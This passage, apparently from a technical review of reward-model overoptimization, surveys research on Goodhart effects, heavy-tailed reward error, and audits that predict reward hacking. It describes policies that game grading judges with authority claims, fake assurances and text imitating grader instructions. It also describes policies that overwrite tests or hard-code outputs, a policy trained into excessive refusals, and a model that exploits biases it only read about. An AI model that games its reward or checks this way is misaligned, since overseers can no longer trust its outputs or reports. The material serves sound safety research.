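relative to its own mean. The slope here is 0.4/1, so quality rises by 0.71 and the other 1.06 points of reward are error. The score overstates the improvement by a factor of 2.5, but quality still rises, and it keeps rising as n grows.

If V and X are not independent, the slope is

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X))

If the variances are now 0.4 and 1.1 and the covariance is −0.5, better responses tend to have lower error. The slope is (0.4 − 0.5)/(0.4 + 1.1 − 1.0) = −0.2. Best-of-16 raises the reward by 1.77 × √0.5 = 1.25 points and lowers quality by 0.25. Rewarding agreement with a mistaken user could produce this pattern.

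This reversal happens only if Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V), which means that each extra point of quality comes, on average, with a loss of more than one point of X. A large error alone isn't enough. With the same variance of 1.1 and no covariance, the slope would be 0.4/1.5 = 0.27, and quality would rise. But an error with less variance than quality can't reverse the slope, because a covariance can't exceed √(Var(V) × Var(X)) in absolute value.

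Reinforcement learning gives the same slope of average quality against average reward. Under the formula for the optimal policy, average reward rises by Var(U)/β and average quality changes by Cov(V, U)/β. With β = 1, average quality rises by 0.4 points in the independent case and falls by 0.1 in the case with negative covariance.

In the normal case the slope is the same at every score, so optimization either always helps or always hurts. In experiments, however, quality often rises at first and then falls.

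### Overoptimization against a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2022. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for the policies' responses.

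Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gold score, measured from its starting value, closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods (this β is not the KL penalty). The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, it puts quality back where it started. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up better under optimization.

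Gao and colleagues explain the two constants with an existing classification of the ways optimizing a measure can fail. A regressional effect occurs when the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, as in the example with variances of 0.4 and 0.6, and quality rises more slowly than the proxy score. This lowers α, but it can't make quality fall if quality and noise are normally distributed.

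An extremal effect occurs when optimization moves responses outside the range where the proxy is accurate. For instance, longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length even past the point where it stops helping. Gao and colleagues think that extremal effects cause most of the decline and therefore most of the β term.

The distinction matters for deciding when to collect new labels. If a developer divides training into k rounds and retrains the reward model on fresh data before each one, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts that the final gold score will rise by βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same from round to round. New labels would thus reduce the extremal loss but not the regressional loss.

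The gold model limits what the experiment can show, because its scores may also depend on features that the named criteria don't cover. If it scores lists too highly, a proxy that does the same will look accurate.

Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

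### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines mathematically whether a KL penalty can protect quality from errors in the reward. The answer depends partly on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, which makes very large values rare but still too likely to ignore.

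Their main theorem concerns a reference policy whose rewards are heavy-tailed. For any target reward, and any limit on the KL divergence above zero, there is a policy that exceeds the target and stays within the limit. The proof takes the responses that score above some high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t. This adds at least about c points to the average reward. If q is the original probability of such a response, the cost in KL divergence is approximately

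(c/t) × log((c/t)/q)

With c = 1 and a heavy tail q = 1/t³, the policy at t = 1,000 must raise the probability of an extreme response from one in a billion to one in a thousand, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.013. At t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is only about 0.00003 for the same gain of at least one point. With an exponential tail, q = e^(−t), the KL divergence is 0.99 at t = 1,000 and approaches 1 as t grows, so moving further into the tail does not reduce it.

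If quality is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy has almost the same average quality. The reward can therefore be very high while quality has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more often raise both the reward and the KL divergence. They did produce a similar failure by adding an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to the reward of a small model. The reward passed one billion and the model's text filled with "the", which clipping the reward would have prevented.

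A different penalty can discourage the same strategy. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses whose probability has risen by a large factor. One version is the logarithm of the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all responses. For the 1/t³ tail above, it is 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty now rises with the threshold. For a family of heavy tails somewhat lighter than this one, Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward, though it doesn't ensure that the remaining gain reflects better quality.

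### Why light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also consider a developer who keeps only responses with a reward above some threshold. They prove that the average quality of these responses grows without limit as the threshold rises if the error X is independent of quality V, X's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit. If X is independent of V but heavy-tailed, average quality instead returns to its original level, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error and so carries little information about quality.

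Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive the corresponding results for best-of-n when quality has a maximum, as it does when answers are simply right or wrong. As n grows:

- With normally distributed error, average quality approaches the maximum.
- With Laplace error, whose tail is exponential, it levels off below the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed error, it eventually falls back to that of a random response.

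All three results assume that error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues show with a counterexample that it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. In their example, quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model is therefore unbiased at every level of quality and perfectly accurate about the best and worst responses.

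Selecting for high reward nevertheless favours mediocre responses. A reward above 4 requires either a response of quality above 4, which has a probability of about 0.00003, or an ordinary response with a large positive error, which has a probability of about 0.018. Responses with a reward above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those with a reward above 4 average 0.32. Kwa and colleagues state that this average approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because the selected responses eventually cluster at the top of the error-prone range, whereas independence would guarantee that it grows without limit.

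Best-of-n can fail when the error varies more for some responses than for others. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normally distributed but its variance depends on quality, best-of-n eventually selects responses at the quality level where that variance is largest. If the error varies most for bad responses, enough sampling makes the result worse than choosing at random.

Other work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, also suggests that dependence between the error and true quality matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and show that the tail of the error determines which one occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free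 and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of true quality. In one of its examples, large errors occur mainly when true quality is low. In that case, optimization drives quality toward zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

### What the tails of real reward models look like

Researchers can observe the score U but usually not the error X, so they often start with how the scores are distributed. Kwa and colleagues examined two older reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although differences in quality could in principle cancel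 out large errors.

If error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues observed should not occur. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality were not independent, because a policy optimized for high error may pick up features that make its responses worse. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.

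In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking to score 10,000 answers to each of many math and programming problems, then compared the scores of correct and wrong answers. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89 percent of cases. In 71 percent of all cases, correct answers had the higher average but wrong answers had the larger variance.

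If both sets of scores are normal, this combination makes best-of-n improve and then decline. The averages matter most when n is small, and the spreads when it is large. With means μ and standard deviations σ for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

For Skywork-Qwen-8B on grade-school math, the reported means are 6.4 and 2.5 and the standard deviations are about 1.5 and 2.7, so n* is about 125. For Skywork-Llama-8B on harder math problems, n* is well over 10,000.

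Average accuracy was still rising at the largest n tested. With Skywork-Qwen-8B, it rose from 33 percent at n = 32 to 39 percent at n = 8,192. On the problems that Yano and colleagues classify as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 16 to 5 percent, though falling accuracy is one of the criteria for that group. The formula also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution far from the average, where a poor fit matters most. On one set of math problems, Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores for wrong answers passed a test of normality only 9 percent of the time.

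Gui and colleagues avoid assuming a distribution. They rank the responses to each prompt by score and let Q(u) be the average quality at quantile u, where u = 1 is the top. The expected quality under best-of-n is then

∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

over u from 0 to 1. For n = 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1 percent of scores, so the result depends on whether high scores still indicate quality there.

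They applied this to 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of responses by score was worse than average, and all six involved programming. With two 7-billion-parameter models, best-of-32 was about 17 percentage points less accurate than a random choice. One of the two was a Starling model, although Kwa and colleagues had found little sign of heavy tails in Starling's scores. Across all combinations, the spread of the highest scores poorly predicted where limiting n would help, with an AUC of 0.36.

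Tail shape also varies by prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated it for 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, the paper scales scores to lie between 0 and 1, so a "heavy" tail there means that many responses score near the maximum. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues requires a different kind of heavy tail, in which a few responses have enormous scores.

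### Covariance, tail behaviour and reach

The unexplained part's covariance with quality therefore matters more than its share of the variance. This covariance can differ between groups of prompts, as it does for agreement with users when they are right and when they are wrong, and it can change as the policy's responses change.

The effect of optimization also depends on how the unexplained part behaves among the highest scores, which its overall variance barely reflects. Suppose a reward model is accurate except in the top 0.1 percent of responses. Gui and colleagues derive a bound under which this flaw can lower the average quality of best-of-16 responses by at most 1.6 percent of the full quality range, and that of best-of-1,000 responses by up to 63 percent. An audit with 32 responses per prompt could easily miss the flaw.

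Finally, the policy has to be able to produce text with the feature. A flaw that only very improbable text can trigger poses little danger to ordinary training. Kwa and colleagues used an automated search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 from that model, for a gain of less than 0.03 points in average reward.

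Whether optimization finds a rare feature also depends on the method. A feature such as triple spacing might add 1.2 points but appear in only one response in a million. Best-of-64 would have a 0.006 percent chance of including it among the candidates. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy from reinforcement learning would use it in about 14 percent of responses, because the formula multiplies its odds by e¹², or about 163,000. But training can reinforce only what the policy writes, and the feature would take a million samples on average to appear once. If the policy starts to favour something similar, such as double spaces, the feature may become common enough for training to find.

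The same limit applies to good responses. Hsu and colleagues represent it as coverage, a measure of how much more often an ideal policy would write its responses than the reference policy does. More capable policies may produce more of both kinds of response. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

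## Whether an audit can predict what a policy will exploit

A given policy may never exploit a flaw that an audit finds in a reward model, such as the bonus for triple spaces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether researchers can tell before training which flaw a policy will exploit first.

### Exposure

The judges in these experiments are language models that mark answers to math problems correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. Such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no mathematics. Lyu and colleagues took 14 families of these responses from earlier research, including stray symbols, gibberish, assurances that the answer is right, and text that imitates instructions to the grader.

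For each judge and family, they measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted a typical example. They also sampled the starting policy 4,000 times to estimate its propensity, the share of its responses that belong to the family. A pattern's exposure is the product of the two. Since the policy writes 256 responses in each training step, the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step is

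exposure = 256 × propensity × false-positive rate

In one run, the policy exploited claims of authority first, although the judge accepted another pattern more often. The policy claimed authority for its answer in 2.13 percent of responses, and the judge accepted 61 percent of those claims, for an exposure of 3.3. In the other pattern, the policy gave an assurance that its answer was correct and pretended to explain it. The judge accepted this 90 percent of the time, but it appeared in only 0.59 percent of responses, so its exposure was 1.4.

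### Testing the prediction

The 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produces these patterns by itself. Lyu and colleagues found them in 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted every one would give an exposure below 0.03. To raise the propensities, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples in which each family made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated the doses so that each family had each dose once. This separated propensity from the false-positive rate, since the two might otherwise vary together.

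They then did 36 training runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers that used it rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. The AUC in the table shows how well each predictor separates exploited from unexploited patterns across the 24 runs with the four main judges.

| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern (of 12) | AUC |
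|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate has a high AUC probably because it rules out the many patterns that a judge hardly ever accepts. Predicting which of the remaining patterns a policy will exploit also requires the propensity. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

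Ordinary accuracy was misleading. One judge with an accuracy of 0.979 led to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was less accurate, at 0.933, but led to exploitation in only one of three.

The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. Six later runs, each with its own starting policy, provide a stronger test. In these runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning data, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. They recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs, while the false-positive rate was wrong in four and propensity was wrong in the other two.

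Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, doubling the exposure about halved the number of steps before exploitation began. The fitted value was 138 steps at an exposure of 2 and 68 steps at an exposure of 4. In the six later runs, exploitation began at 62 to 73 percent of the predicted step, which was early but within the range the researchers had recorded.

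### Hard prompts and later takeovers

The policy exploited the judges only when it trained on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not when it trained on easy problems, which the original model had solved five to seven times.

The training algorithm helps explain this. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, here eight, and reinforces those that score above their group's average. The strength of the reinforcement is the advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses, an accepted response has an advantage of

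√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of early responses to hard problems and about 64 percent of those to easy ones. At these rates, an accepted response gets an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one, so each accepted exploit moved the policy much further on a hard problem. The two sets of problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

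Advantages can also be negative. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore tried a second score:

propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

This raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by ranking patterns on easy problems lower. It also explains why one prediction failed. In four extra runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one pattern, as a developer might after finding a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern to spread in three of those runs. In the fourth, it predicted a pattern that the judge accepted 30 percent of the time. The judge already accepted 26 percent of the policy's responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never spread.

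The prediction covers only the first exploit. In six runs, another pattern spread later, and the judge always accepted it more often than the first. Once the first exploit fills most groups, a group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate. A second pattern can then spread only if the judge accepts it more often than the first and the policy still produces it. In the run with the claims of authority, the pattern that the judge accepted 90 percent of the time never took over because it had disappeared from the policy's responses.

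### From verdicts to graded scores

Lyu and colleagues studied judges that accept or reject an answer, so applying their result to reward models with graded scores is an inference. Their second score suggests how to do it. When rewards are 0 or 1, the false-positive rate is the average reward for a pattern, q is the average reward overall, and √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation. The equivalent for a reward model would be

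propensity × (average score with the pattern − average score) / standard deviation

with the averages and standard deviation taken over responses to one prompt. Suppose that 30 percent of responses use a list and score 0.1 standard deviations above average, while one in a million uses triple spaces and scores a full standard deviation above average. The list's value is 0.03 and the other's is 0.000001, so the weaker preference should affect the policy first.

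Graded scores may also make exploitation easier. The exploits in these experiments replace the answer, but a policy can add a list or a compliment to a correct answer and earn the bonus without losing the reward for correctness.

Some evidence suggests that measurements before optimization are informative for graded scores. The reward gap that Shapira and colleagues measured predicted whether best-of-n would increase agreement with the user. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a much less visible preference under GRPO. They gave a language model a favourite animal, such as the elephant, and used it as the judge. The policies wrote lists of invented words or numbers that never named an animal, and the judge scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to the text.

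Researchers compared policies trained with judges that favoured different animals. In 17 of 46 settings, the policies' own preferences moved toward their judges' animals, at a 5 percent false-discovery rate. The effects were small, often a change of a few percent in the relative probability of two animal names. In two settings, the researchers gave both policies the average of the two judges' scores, and the effect disappeared.

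Before training, Kim and Choi also tested whether the judge gave extra points to lists that would shift the policy toward the animal. They changed the policy's weights slightly in the direction that favours the animal's name and recorded which lists became more likely. The correlation between these changes in likelihood and the judge's score differences predicted the size of the final effect moderately well (r = 0.49 across 35 settings).

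The prediction could fail as the policy changed. Late in training, the same measurement agreed with the direction of the final effect in only 51 of 102 pairs of runs, no better than chance. Of 12 settings with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the three with the weakest initial alignment showed no effect. In the other nine, the policy began to move in the predicted direction, but only six had a clear effect by the end, and in two of those six the policy had moved away from the judge's preference.

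A preference in the reward model can also reach the policy in weakened form. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, added feedback that favoured an odd marker, such as a short run of emoji, whenever a document contained a rare trigger. When these examples made up 1 percent of the data, the trained policies became only slightly more likely to produce the marker after the trigger. A test based on this shift had an AUC of 0.756 in distinguishing these policies from policies trained without the documents. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning reduced the reward model's bias instead of amplifying it.

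### Why the starting policy is not enough

Exposure compares patterns within one training run. Predicting when exploitation will take over in different runs is harder. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found this in *SimHack*, where they trained models on programming problems with a known loophole. In one version, the policy could overwrite the tests that graded its program. They defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half the responses exploited the loophole.

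Policies that exploited the loophole more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different times when the researchers changed the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem or the learning rate, and the timing varied even between runs with identical settings.

The initial frequency of behaviours could also mislead about which one would spread. In a second version, the policy could pass by satisfying a few visible example tests. Many early programs that passed this way were simply wrong, and few openly hard-coded the expected outputs, but hard-coding came to dominate.

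Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probabilities that the policy answers correctly, exploits the loophole or does neither. At each simulated step, it samples some responses and updates these probabilities. It also updates the probabilities for other problems, because an exploit learned on one problem can spread to the rest. The researchers fitted the update rules to real training runs.

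A simulator that used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training set-ups. Its error for the median onset was 11.3 percent, and its ranking of the set-ups had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up did worse, with an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much between runs.

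Training on easy problems first made exploitation begin earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that the hard problems that come later yield few correct answers to compete with exploits, which fits the results of Lyu and colleagues. In real runs, four problem orders chosen with the simulator delayed onset by 97 percent on average, compared with four standard orders. The simulator can predict when a known exploit will begin, but it can't reveal unknown ones because it needs reference runs in which someone can label the exploit.

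Other research also suggests that the interaction between policy and reward matters. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added up the advantages of responses that exploited the reward at the start of training. The sign of the total correctly predicted in 33 of 39 runs whether exploitation would die out, but its size did not show which countermeasure worked best.

Rare patterns make it difficult to predict what a policy will exploit. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 7 in 10,000. The research group EleutherAI tried to estimate smaller rates with importance sampling. It fine-tuned a copy of the policy on exploits and used the copy's reasoning to prompt the original, so that exploits appeared more often. It then corrected for how unlikely the original was to produce that reasoning. Early in training, the estimates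 were too low by orders of magnitude.

Monitoring during training gives less warning but can reflect changes in the policy. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a score based on probes of the policy rose past 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before a quarter of the responses exploited the reward.

### Recovering the reward from a trained policy

An auditor can infer what the reward favoured by comparing the policy before and after training. Beigi and colleagues do this without access to the reward model, using the same log-ratio formula that Christian and colleagues used to compare Gemma and Llama. If a policy used lists in 10 percent of its responses before training and 40 percent afterward, the odds of a list rose sixfold, from 1/9 to 2/3. If nothing else changed, the inferred reward for a list is log 6, or about 1.8, in units of β.

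Beigi and colleagues estimated this reward with a neural network. For each prompt, they gave the network one response from the trained policy and several from the original, and trained it to score the trained policy's response highest. They then trained new policies on the inferred rewards. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new policies' responses to those of the policies they were imitating 46 to 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

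The sparse autoencoder described earlier then divides the inferred reward into features. The researchers compare each feature's average contribution in responses known to be exploits with its usual contribution. They flag a feature as suspicious if its contribution in the exploits is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. For a policy that refused too many harmless requests, they found 19 such features, which covered refusal phrases, hedging and appeals to safety.

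Scoring responses by the combined contribution of the suspicious features detected exploits with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 in three tests, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward score. An auditor can use this to identify what a policy has already exploited. It gives little information about flaws the policy hasn't found, since those leave no difference between the two policies. Many different rewards can also explain the same change in behaviour.

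### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI had to work backward in this way when its models began to mention goblins. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and included the words "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed them. Since the release, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company did not find these increases especially alarming at the time.

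The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that many of the goblin mentions were in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which added an instruction to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

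OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to responses with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were. Responses with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words themselves.

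The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it. OpenAI suspects that this happened because developers reused a model's responses as fine-tuning data, which made the next model more likely to produce the same words. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with an unusual number that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

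OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex.

### What could have caught the goblins earlier

An audit before training would first have needed enough prompts with the Nerdy instruction. If auditors had sampled 1,000 prompts in proportion to ChatGPT's traffic, only about 25 would have included it. If one in 100 responses to those prompts mentioned a goblin, the auditors would probably have seen no goblins.

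They would also have needed a way to notice a word nobody suspected. The automated search described earlier can suggest such features, but it keeps only those a judge dislikes. OpenAI describes a single goblin as harmless or even charming, so a judge comparing two responses might well prefer the one with the goblin. The problem was how often the word appeared across many responses, which comparing two responses cannot reveal.

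Comparing word frequencies before and after selection could have avoided both difficulties. Auditors could sample 64 responses to each Nerdy prompt, keep the one with the highest reward, and look for words that are more common in the selected responses. They would not need to suspect goblins in advance. Suppose that 2 percent of the original responses mention a creature and that these score one standard deviation higher on average. If scores are normally distributed, about one in eight selected responses would mention a creature, an increase that would be easy to see with a few hundred prompts.

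Lamparth and colleagues recommend a similar test for methods that correct a reward model's biases. They advise developers to try at least two policies, under best-of-n or policy optimization, and to track how features such as length, confidence and agreement change. Developers tracking a fixed list of features would still have missed the goblins. OpenAI's reward was supposed to encourage playfulness, and it may also have favoured the goblins for being playful. Auditors could check this by comparing its scores for pairs of equally playful metaphors, only one of which mentions a creature.

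Even a successful audit of the Nerdy reward would not have shown that the goblin habit would spread to other prompts. To detect this, developers would have had to keep sampling the policy without the Nerdy instruction during training, as OpenAI eventually did, and look for goblins in the responses they planned to reuse. Lyu and colleagues deliberately raised their policy's propensities by adding a small share of examples to its fine-tuning data. Reusing responses that mention goblins can accidentally raise the next model's propensity to mention them, so an exposure measured on one model may be too low for its successor.

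### Exploiting biases that training never rewarded

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that a model can also learn to exploit biases that its reward does not contain. The researchers invented 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes even where it doesn't belong, and trained a language model on synthetic documents that described them as real biases of reward models. This alone barely changed how often the model followed them. The researchers then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to reward 47 of the biases, and removed fine-tuning examples in which the other five could apply.

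The model also began to exploit the five biases that the researchers had held out, as well as new ones that it read about in a prompt. For example, when a prompt included a news article claiming that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, the model put an unnecessary code block in its answer about solar panels. An audit of the reward signal would have found no bonus for any of these behaviours. The experiment depends on information that the researchers planted, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

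Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Their model also exploited the held-out biases after training on pairs of high-reward and low-reward responses, but training on the high-reward responses alone generalized less well. In the version trained on pairs, one sparse autoencoder feature was active during several unrelated exploits, including adding needless decimal places and recommending films. It was also active on the documents that had described the biases, but in the original Llama model it was active mainly on scientific and technical text.

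## What happens when a found feature is subtracted

Once auditors know that a reward model favours a feature such as length, they can estimate how many points the feature adds and subtract them. The null-space projection described earlier makes this correction inside the model's activations. Residualization adjusts the finished score, so it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

### Residualization and cross-fitting

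The analyst measures some surface features φ of each response, such as its length, and fits a regression g that predicts the score from those features alone. The adjusted score is whatever the regression can't predict:

r_adj(x, y) = r(x, y) − g(φ(x, y))

If the analyst fits g on the same responses it will correct, g partly fits their noise and the subtraction removes too much. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the responses into, say, five groups and correcting each group with a regression fitted on the other four. All responses to one prompt go into the same group, so the regression that corrects a response is never fitted on other responses to the same prompt.

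The residual defined earlier is what remains of the score after subtracting the named criteria. Residualization instead subtracts surface features, in the hope of removing only the spurious part of that residual and keeping the criteria.

### A controlled test on code

In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) tested the method on a smaller version of the DeBERTa reward model. For each of 353 short programming problems, they prepared a correct solution and a buggy one that differed by a single change, then made a commented copy of each. Comments don't affect what a program does, and the researchers ran every version against the problem's tests to confirm this.

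| Comparison | Original score | After residualization |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained by commenting correct code | 0.083 | −0.041 |
| Points gained by commenting buggy code | 0.154 | 0.035 |
| Lead of correct over buggy code, both uncommented | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Lead of correct over buggy code, both commented | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Uncommented correct code beats commented buggy code | 50.7% | 58.6% |
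| Commented correct code beats uncommented buggy code | 61.5% | 55.0% |

When only the buggy solution had comments, the original reward model did no better than chance. Residualization narrowed the gap between the last two rows from 10.8 percentage points to just under 4. The remaining effects of comments are not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of about 0.1 points.

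Correct code still outscored buggy code by almost the same margin after the regression removed the effect of comments, largely because of how Weon and Kang designed the test. Their correct and buggy solutions have comments equally often, so comments carry no information about correctness, and removing their effect can't remove any such information. In ordinary data, comments may be correlated with correctness, so the same regression could remove some of it.

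Even in this test, the result depended on which features the correction included. The reward model penalized a single bare comment line by 0.20 to 0.23 points but rewarded fuller documentation. A correction based only on length therefore made the problem worse, raising the bonus for documenting correct code from 0.08 to 0.62 points. The full correction did not transfer reliably to other kinds of edits. When the researchers applied it to three kinds they had not used to fit it, the correction overshot one effect, reduced another and enlarged the third.

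### When surface features and quality go together

Weon and Kang also applied residualization to data in which surface features help predict the right answer. In one test, a model scored how well each sentence of a passage answered a question. The models they tested judge relevance rather than reward, but the statistical problem is the same. The researchers trained a predictor on surface features alone, such as how many words a sentence shares with the question, and singled out the sentences it misclassified.

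Residualization raised the AUC of the scores from 0.706 to 0.882 on those sentences but lowered it from 0.932 to 0.836 on all sentences. The adjusted scores were also worse at ranking the candidate sentences for a single question, which is how best-of-n would use them. In every observational setting where the singled-out examples improved, agreement with the labels fell over the full dataset.

The improvement is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose those examples because their surface features were misleading, so removing surface features tends to help there whether or not the score relied on them. In an idealized model of an unbiased score, subtraction raised the AUC on examples chosen this way from 0.903 to 0.987 but lowered the overall AUC from 0.973 to 0.748.

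A little algebra shows what goes wrong. Suppose the reward is r = q + aφ, where q is true quality, φ is a surface feature and a is the reward model's bias toward it. Both q and φ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. A regression of r on φ then has a slope of a + ρ, and subtracting the prediction gives

r_adj = q + aφ − (a + ρ)φ = q − ρφ

Subtraction removes the bias, but the adjusted score now penalizes the feature to the extent that it accompanies quality. With a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, subtraction raises the correlation between reward and quality from 0.92 to 0.95, but if ρ is 0.5 instead, it lowers the correlation from 0.94 to 0.87.

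The analyst cannot tell from the slope alone whether the reward is biased toward the feature. A slope of 0.5 could come from a bias of 0.5 toward a feature unrelated to quality, or from an unbiased reward and a feature whose correlation with quality is 0.5. With normal distributions and the right amount of noise in the unbiased reward, the scores and features have the same joint distribution in both cases. Subtraction recovers quality perfectly in the first case but discards part of it in the second.

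Ratings of quality help to separate the two, because the analyst can include them in the regression and subtract only the feature's own coefficient. But noisy ratings leave some of the confusion in place. For an unbiased reward, the feature's coefficient should be zero, but with a rating of reliability λ it is

ρ(1 − λ) / (1 − λρ²)

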